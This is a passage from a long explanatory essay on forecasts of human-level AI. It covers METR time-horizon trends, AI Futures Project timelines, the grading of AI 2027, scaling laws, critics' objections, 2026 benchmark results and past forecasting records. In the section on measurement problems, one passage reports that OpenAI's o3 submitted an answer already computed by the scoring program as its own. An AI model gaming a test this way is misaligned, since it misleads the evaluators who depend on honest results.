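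Some argue that the line should bend upward. If AI eventually outdoes people at tasks of every length, its horizon will become infinite, which steady doubling can never achieve. Later doublings could also be easier, because a one-year project may require nearly the same skills as a six-month one. Forecasters disagree about how soon the line would bend, and the data so far can't settle it.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

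The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's forecasters chose the time horizon they thought such a system would have, estimated the effective compute needed to reach it, and worked out when a developer would have that much.

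AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the forecast dates moved earlier that April. METR's new tasks showed a faster trend, and newly tested models stayed on it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced the task length to one year.

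By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were dissatisfied with the method. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon did. They now preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

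Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The starting figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, while METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study. METR thought its own figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. With the other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a date around September 2027 and an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029.

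The full model also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and the forecasters then adjust its output by judgment. These are their median dates for an automated coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The medians don't show how much the forecasters differ in confidence. In August, Kokotajlo put 80 percent of his probability between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's equivalent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

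Kokotajlo got similar dates from extrapolating time horizons, uplift and company revenue, which encouraged him. The agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because he chose the parameters for all three. He and his coauthors acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

### *AI 2027* and its grades

Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland explained in a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for a slightly stronger version of the automated coder was 2030. Many readers nevertheless took the title for a forecast.

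But most of the authors thought the single most likely year was close to 2027. Their forecasts had a long tail of later dates, which put the median after the most likely year. So they could reasonably set a story in 2027 while thinking that the real events would probably come later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened and concluded that the quantities they had predicted were advancing at about 65 percent of the expected pace.

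| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, and so put it slightly later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

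Their grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The graph the forecasters originally shared contained an error, and METR's measurements advanced at 0.66 times the pace of its curve. The measurements advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the graph. Critics may fairly hold the forecasters to the graph, since that is what people saw.

A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent came largely from benchmark scores and data center construction. Uplift, on which the whole scenario depends, was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. By August, with more data, the authors put the overall pace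 at 70 to 90 percent. They also admitted that China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario had predicted.

### Can the measurements bear this much weight?

METR can measure a model's horizon accurately only if the model fails enough of its test tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so its 12-hour estimate had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.7 doublings apart, which would take eleven months at the fastest rate. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

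The human times are uncertain too. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people, many from its staff's own circles. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human times could easily make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but they never changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent in the tests. A constant 2.3-fold error would move the date for a given task by three and a half months at the fastest rate and eight months at the slowest. Errors would matter more if METR had used stronger programmers for the harder tasks, because the error would then grow with task length and distort the trend.

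According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for AI overall, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Even if human times were measured perfectly, a doubling in one part of the range might therefore take more progress than a doubling in another.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticizes the 50 percent threshold because an employee who fails half the time is not much use. He considers unreliability the main problem with present AI. METR also publishes horizons at 80 percent success, which are much shorter. Mythos Preview's was about four hours, compared with 16 hours at 50 percent. Closing that gap would take two more doublings, so using the stricter threshold delays a forecast by six months at the fastest doubling rate and thirteen at the slowest.

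Requiring 99 percent reliability would delay the forecast much more. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its 99 percent horizon would be about a seventieth of its 50 percent horizon, or 14 minutes for an AI model with a 16-hour horizon. Closing that gap would take six doublings, or between a year and a half and just over three years. Marcus points out that there is no data at 95 or 99 percent, so nobody knows whether those horizons are growing at the same rate.

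Cheating can also distort the results. In 2025 METR caught OpenAI's o3 model finding the answer that a scoring program had already computed and submitting it as its own. Undetected cheating makes a model's measured horizon too long. METR counts detected cheating as failure, which can make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating.

The most damaging objection is that the tests are unlike real work. METR itself lists some of the differences, which Witkin quotes. A computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, so models may be improving fastest on the kind of task that METR can measure.

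Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tests this with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He finds that models at OpenAI succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the limit is 9 minutes. The equivalent limits inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

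If the gap stayed at 33-fold, five doublings would close it, which would take 15 months at the fastest rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If so, the benchmark trend is the wrong one to extend. However, employees choose which tasks to give an AI, and as models improve, they probably hand over harder and vaguer work, which would lower the success rate at any given task length.

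Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap in time horizons between METR's tasks and AI companies' internal tasks at only two- or threefold and reports no sign that it is growing rapidly. Part of the disagreement may come from the success rate used. If *b* were 1 on METR's tasks but 0.5 on messier real ones, where success depends less on length, a threefold gap at 50 percent success would become twelvefold at 80 percent. The same article estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's. A model's horizon evidently varies with the type of task and the success rate required, so forecasters have to choose the one that matters for their question.

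METR has tried to answer some of these criticisms. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

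### Is AI speeding up its own development?

All the dates given so far could be too late if AI has begun to speed up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, works through simple models of how this might happen. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they wanted to know whether to expect the rapid progress of the past five years to accelerate.

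Whether AI's help with research makes progress accelerate depends on how much harder each advance is than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's ability doubles in four months, and each doubling makes research go twice as fast. If each doubling also takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next takes three months and the one after that 2.25. Even an endless series of these doublings would take only 16 months in total, so progress accelerates sharply. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research, the next takes five months, and progress slows even though AI is helping.

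Direct tests have shown fairly small effects. In one, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem volunteers had already worked on for nearly two years. The best two models improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people spend roughly $2,500 worth of work on each percentage point.

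Companies' own figures look more dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That does not make research five times as fast, because researchers also choose experiments, wait for computers to run them, and interpret the results.

In November 2026, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR published the strongest evidence yet that AI progress was accelerating. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's scores for its own models, including three unreleased ones, began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. These findings apply to abilities that are easy to measure,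 so they leave open how much judgment has improved.

Outsiders cannot check the attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR ruled out extra computing power as the main cause, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The evidence for a lasting acceleration also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue from the public models alone that Mythos Preview brought a single jump rather than a lasting change in pace.

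The study changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, by attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by then. All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a higher bar than an automated coder. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

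They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

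These methods do not provide independent confirmation, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or employees' reports. An error in how one company's progress looks from the inside could affect several of them at once. The authors also reversed their assessment very suddenly. In February they had graded uplift as far behind *AI 2027*, but in November they put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario.

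The forecast applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters are urging companies to pause or slow development. If companies do so, the lack of a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027 will not show whether the forecast was wrong.

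## Is the essential technology in hand now?

Forecasters who extend a trend in AI ability assume that the methods behind it will keep working. Some AI developers go further and claim that these methods can reach human level with larger neural networks, more computing power and further training, without any new idea about how intelligence works. Bostrom and McCarthy disagreed about a similar claim when the best-known AI was a chess program. Today's claim has more support, because current methods already produce systems with a wide range of abilities.

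### Christiano's cautious version

In 2016, before any of today's language models existed, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that developers might reach AGI by training neural networks with far more computing power, without discovering anything fundamental about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AGI. His argument still required developers to find out which network designs and training methods worked.

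His main evidence was that, over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required researchers to understand thinking. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent, which was enough for his purpose of persuading safety researchers to prepare for it. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, or by 2026 to 2036.

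### What the scaling laws predict

Christiano had no formula for how much extra computing power would help. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues supplied one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each one's loss, its average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 13.5 percent would have a loss of 2.

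They found that the loss falls as a small power of training compute:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, spent as efficiently as possible, and *C*₀ is a constant that depends partly on how the text is divided into tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 percent. For a model that starts with a loss of 2, the formula gives:

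| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 2.00 | 14% |
| 10 times | 1.78 | 17% |
| 100 times | 1.59 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 1.42 | 24% |

Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The returns diminished steeply but predictably, and the trend held as compute grew by a factor of 100 million. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A company could therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it.

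The formula must fail eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce the loss to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a minimum loss to the equation and treats it as a local empirical model, which may not hold outside the measured range. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would begin to contradict each other at 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 used about a third of that amount. Grok 4 used hundreds of times 10²⁴ FLOP, and the larger models still improved.

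The contradiction arose because Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models rather than more text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times as large and twice as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind study that Cotra took into account that year, corrected this to about 3.2 times for both. The researchers tested the advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text. Chinchilla did better. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later questioned some of their fitted numbers but supported increasing model size and text equally.

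A larger problem for the claim that current methods suffice is that loss does not directly measure ability. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to check whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks, and that smooth progress in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. Nobody knows what loss would correspond to human-level AI. Human performance is no guide, because Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at guessing the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which was clearly not a human-level AI.

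### What the laboratory leaders claim

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". He meant AGI as OpenAI had traditionally understood it, which according to Time is a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This is a much stronger claim than Christiano's, but Altman gave no argument for it. In the same essay he described models trained to reason as the "next paradigm" and expected OpenAI to build things "we can barely imagine now". He therefore probably meant that OpenAI could see a route and expected to solve the problems along the way, not that it already had every necessary method.

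OpenAI's *Ten years* (December 2025) is more modest and says the company has "a shot to succeed at our mission". But the mission includes making AGI benefit humanity, so Altman could have doubted that part and remained just as confident about the technology.

Dario Amodei, who guided the 2020 scaling research and now runs Anthropic, has a more definite theory. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reaffirmed what he calls the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he first wrote down in 2017. It holds that clever methods matter far less than a few ingredients, including computing power, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps producing improvement as developers scale it up. He said that reinforcement learning now follows the same pattern as next-word prediction, improving steadily on many kinds of task each time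 the training compute is multiplied.

Amodei expects "geniuses in a data center" within a few years, possibly in 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* points out that Anthropic does not seem to be investing as though it fully believed this. But a company growing tenfold a year can ruin itself by buying computers slightly too early, so its caution is weak evidence of whether Amodei thinks the methods will work.

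### What the critics think is missing

Some of the leading critics helped create the methods they now consider insufficient. Ilya Sutskever worked on the Toronto image network of 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI. In a November 2025 podcast interview, he said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and doubted that a hundred times more computing power would transform them. He compared a model to a student who practices for programming contests for 10,000 hours. A student who does almost as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career, having learned something that carries over to other work.

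One reply is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, but argued that it doesn't explain why people learn mathematics and programming quickly, since their distant ancestors did neither. He expected that in 5 to 20 years a system would learn as well as a person. He and Amodei therefore disagree more about what remains to be discovered than about whether human-level AI is near.

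Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away. He listed several missing abilities, including continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A model normally starts each conversation with the same parameters, so it doesn't learn from last month's correction as an employee would.

Karpathy, who had run Tesla's work on self-driving cars, also stressed reliability. He thought that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90 to 99 percent and then to 99.9, took about the same work. Those nines matter greatly in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes only 37 percent of jobs, while one who gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes 90 percent. Karpathy considered all these problems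 difficult but solvable, so his ten years are an estimate of the work left, not a rejection of the whole approach.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that training machines to predict the next word is the wrong approach. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that a machine needs a "world model", which predicts the results of its possible actions so that it can compare plans before acting. He thinks next-word prediction does not give a machine an adequate world model. He proposed training networks on video and other sensory data to predict a simplified description of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

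In 2024 he supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If two million optic nerve fibers each carry about ten bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. But children blind from birth receive almost none of this data and still learn to reason normally, a point much like Bostrom's reply to Jenkins. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that reasoning requires video. It may be better evidence about physical skills, although blind children learn those too, partly through touch.

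In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), published a report by a panel of 24 researchers it had convened, which listed similar gaps. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that AI systems had trouble with long-term planning, causal reasoning and the physical world, could not learn continuously, and lacked structured memory of particular events.

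The panel also surveyed 475 people, and 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67 percent of the respondents were academics and only 19 percent worked at companies. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* called the investment in scaling a dead end, which goes beyond what the respondents said, because scaling could be insufficient by itself and still be a large part of the solution.

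The answers also don't imply a late date. In December 2024, around the time of the AAAI survey, the much larger AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the date for machines that could do every task. The two surveys had different respondents, but their results are consistent if many researchers expect somebody to find the missing ideas within two decades. Both surveys came before the models of 2026.

### What the results of 2026 show

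ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, is the best test so far of whether AI can deal with something unfamiliar. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured how many actions members of the public needed for each level, and an AI loses points for using too many.

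ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 under two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter set-up used features that OpenAI had designed for Astra. These features preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that earlier work remained available.

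| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard set-up, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent on the same set-up. The improvement is still very large, and it is strong evidence that large neural networks can do more than repeat patterns from their training, because Astra had to work out how each game behaved.

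The result also weakens part of Sutskever's objection. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. But Astra had been trained on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and the test counts only what happens after the game begins. Its best run also cost about $19,000. Even spread over a hundred games, that would be $190 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

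ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most work has neither. A perfect score shows that current methods are enough to learn small, orderly environments, which critics had reason to doubt, but it cannot show that they are enough to run a department or raise a child.

FrontierMath Tier 4 tests depth instead of novelty. Mathematicians wrote the problems for Epoch AI. The problems are meant to resemble parts of mathematical research and have answers that a computer can check. The best AI score was about 5 percent in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 98 percent, solving all but one of the 43 problems in the corrected set. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, though it agreed not to train on them.

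This result is strong evidence against another of LeCun's arguments, that a system which produces one word at a time must drift into error. If each word had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, a 10,000-word answer would avoid such an error only about 0.005 percent of the time. Models now solve problems with chains of reasoning that long, so they must be able to correct many of their mistakes. Correcting mistakes is easier in mathematics than in most subjects, because a model can often check a step by calculation. The test also supplies the questions, so it doesn't show whether a model can choose problems worth solving.

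Performance also remains very uneven. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a mathematical problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. Yet the same model scored 7.8 percent on games that ordinary people can solve. That combination would be surprising in a person, and it is a good reason not to infer general ability from a single difficult achievement.

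Evidence from longer projects is mixed. OpenAI also reports that Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a video game that takes most people over twenty hours. This shows that a model can pursue a goal through thousands of decisions, but players can recover from mistakes in the game, and many guides to it are online. In METR's November tests, models improved at long tasks that a computer could score but produced no useful designs for new AI evaluations. Amodei argued in the Patel interview that other fields would follow as developers found better ways to check the work. If he is right, models have poor judgment because they lack suitable training, whereas if Sutskever is right, training on one field after another will never produce judgment that carries over to a new one.

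Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath involves a body, so high scores on them provide almost no evidence about physical work. Driverless taxis show that neural networks can handle a demanding physical task, but the public could not hail one until years after a faultless demonstration ride that Karpathy recalled from 2014. Household robots were further behind. When 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 model in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Robots might lag because they lack a world model, or because data is short, since no collection of touch and movement data compares with the text on the internet. How much this lag matters depends, as it did for Bostrom's list, on whether human-level AI has to do physical work.

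### Which additions count as new?

Both sides can cite the same system as evidence, because developers keep adding things to the neural network.

| Addition | Reason to call it the same technology | Reason to call it a new idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Turing was already teaching a machine by reward and punishment in 1950 | Altman called the reasoning models it produced a new paradigm |
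| Tool use | The network still only writes text, which another program runs | The other program follows exact rules, which the network does not |
| External memory | The network's parameters stay the same | It raised Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent |

Tool use matters most to Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that neural networks need to work with explicit symbols and rules. An ordinary addition program gets every sum right, including sums nobody has tried, while a network that learned addition from examples may not. In a 2025 article, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that models that write and run code are the combination he had recommended. ARC Prize observed Astra doing this in a third set-up that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another for combat and another to predict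 the patrols. Marcus can call this a hybrid system, though Amodei can answer that nobody built it by hand, because a large network had learned to write the programs it needed.

The memory result is just as ambiguous. Astra had the same parameters in both set-ups, and with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter it beat its best Standard score by 34 points. This could mean that Astra already had the intelligence and the Standard set-up kept making it forget. But people can remember what they were thinking a minute ago without an engineer's help, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard set-up.

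Anyone who claims that current methods suffice therefore has to say what date "current" refers to. Someone who said in 2020 that a larger GPT-3, trained only to predict text, would become AGI cannot count Astra as confirmation, because OpenAI also used a lot of reinforcement learning. Amodei's hypothesis covers Astra, but it allows any training goal that scales, so almost any successful large network would confirm it. Similarly, if a model with better memory reaches human level, critics can say that memory was the missing idea all along.

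For a forecast, how long an addition takes matters more than whether it counts as new. OpenAI tripled Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score by switching on two settings, one that preserved the model's reasoning and one that condensed its conversations. The kind of world model LeCun wants could take many years, and he might be wrong about how to build one.

Human-level AI may or may not require continual learning. Patel argued to Amodei that it matters, using the example of a video editor who becomes much more useful after six months of learning a client's tastes. Amodei doubts that a model has to learn like this, though he admits that nobody knows yet. It might be enough for the model to read a record of the earlier work before each task. A model that can take in a million tokens has room for about 750,000 words, or 25 days of hearing and reading at 30,000 words a day. Six months would need about seven times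 as much room, which developers could plausibly provide. They don't know whether reading such a record would give a model the editor's judgment or only the information written down.

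## How accurate have the dates for human-level AI been?

Human-level AI has not arrived by any of the forecast dates that have passed, unless present systems count, and most researchers don't think they do. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because until human-level AI arrives, any date forecast for it must be either wrong or still in the future.

### The best-known dates

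Forecasters predicted very different events, so it is fairest to judge each forecast by the event it described. Alan Turing's forecast in *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950) concerned only a five-minute conversation. Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 is for a stricter version of Turing's test, set out in his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this version uses three human judges and three human "foils", who compete with the machine to seem human, so a chatbot wouldn't pass just by fooling a casual user.

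Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has given several dates. In 2022 he thought AGI would most likely exist by 2029 (Fortune, 2022). In 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In the same interview he said it might take two years, until April 2026 (Tangermann, *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years*). By December 2025 he was saying that xAI might reach AGI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026. Gizmodo (2025) pointed out that his end-of-2025 date was about to pass.

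For the early forecasts, the wording below follows the original texts that Muehlhauser tracked down. The last column gives the position in late 2026.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Judges have at most a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes | About 2000 | Failed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Failed |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | Disputed |
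| Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines and transform science | 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation, or about 1997 | Failed |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life*, 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Failed, but he denied saying it |
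| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Failed |
| McCarthy, 1977 | The breakthroughs AI needs | 1982 to 2477 | Open |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI | About 2010 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Goertzel, 2006 | A "positive singularity", if people really try | 2016 | Disputed |
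| Musk, 2022 | AGI | 2029 | Open |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Failed |

The failed forecasts were off by decades. Simon expected to wait 20 years for human-level AI, and 66 have now passed. Good expected to wait 16 years, and 64 have passed. These errors are minimums, because they grow every year until human-level AI arrives.

A few forecasts are hard to grade even with the original wording. Good gave better than even odds in 1965, and an event with a 60 percent chance, for example, should fail to happen four times in ten. Minsky's "our lifetime" could cover younger colleagues who are still alive. Goertzel could say that nobody really tried. Musk could argue that AI in 2025 already knew more than any one person, but his later dates suggest that he didn't think his forecast had come true.

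McCarthy's forecast is safe until 2477, which shows that a forecaster can avoid failure by saying very little.

### A database of 95 dates

Famous forecasts are a poor sample, because people remember the bold ones. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected a larger set of 257 predictions about AI, made since 1950, for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed the collection in *How We're Predicting AI*. Most predictions had no date. Some of these described what would follow if somebody built a certain kind of AI, and others were philosophical claims, such as that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 predictions gave a timeline for human-level AI.

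Few of those 95 came with a clear year and probability, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year using these rules:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster named a year with a 50 percent chance, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the date of the median expert.
- If the forecaster dated only a weaker or a stronger machine, such as superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. There were few of these, with about as many weaker machines as stronger ones.

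Some phrases still required judgment. "Within thirty years", written in 2000, could be read as a range with its midpoint in 2015 or as a deadline of 2030. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a more extreme example. People who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's rules could put their predicted dates 50 years apart.

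Forecasts were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and colleagues later calculated a standard deviation of 26 years, even after leaving out every date beyond 2100. Two forecasts fifty years apart cannot both be close to the truth, so many of these dates must be wrong by decades, no matter when human-level AI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala also used the data to test two popular ideas about how people choose their dates. One is the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. They rejected the idea because only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

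AI Impacts found further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law. If the law were true, a 30-year-old forecaster would expect AI in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, or almost zero.

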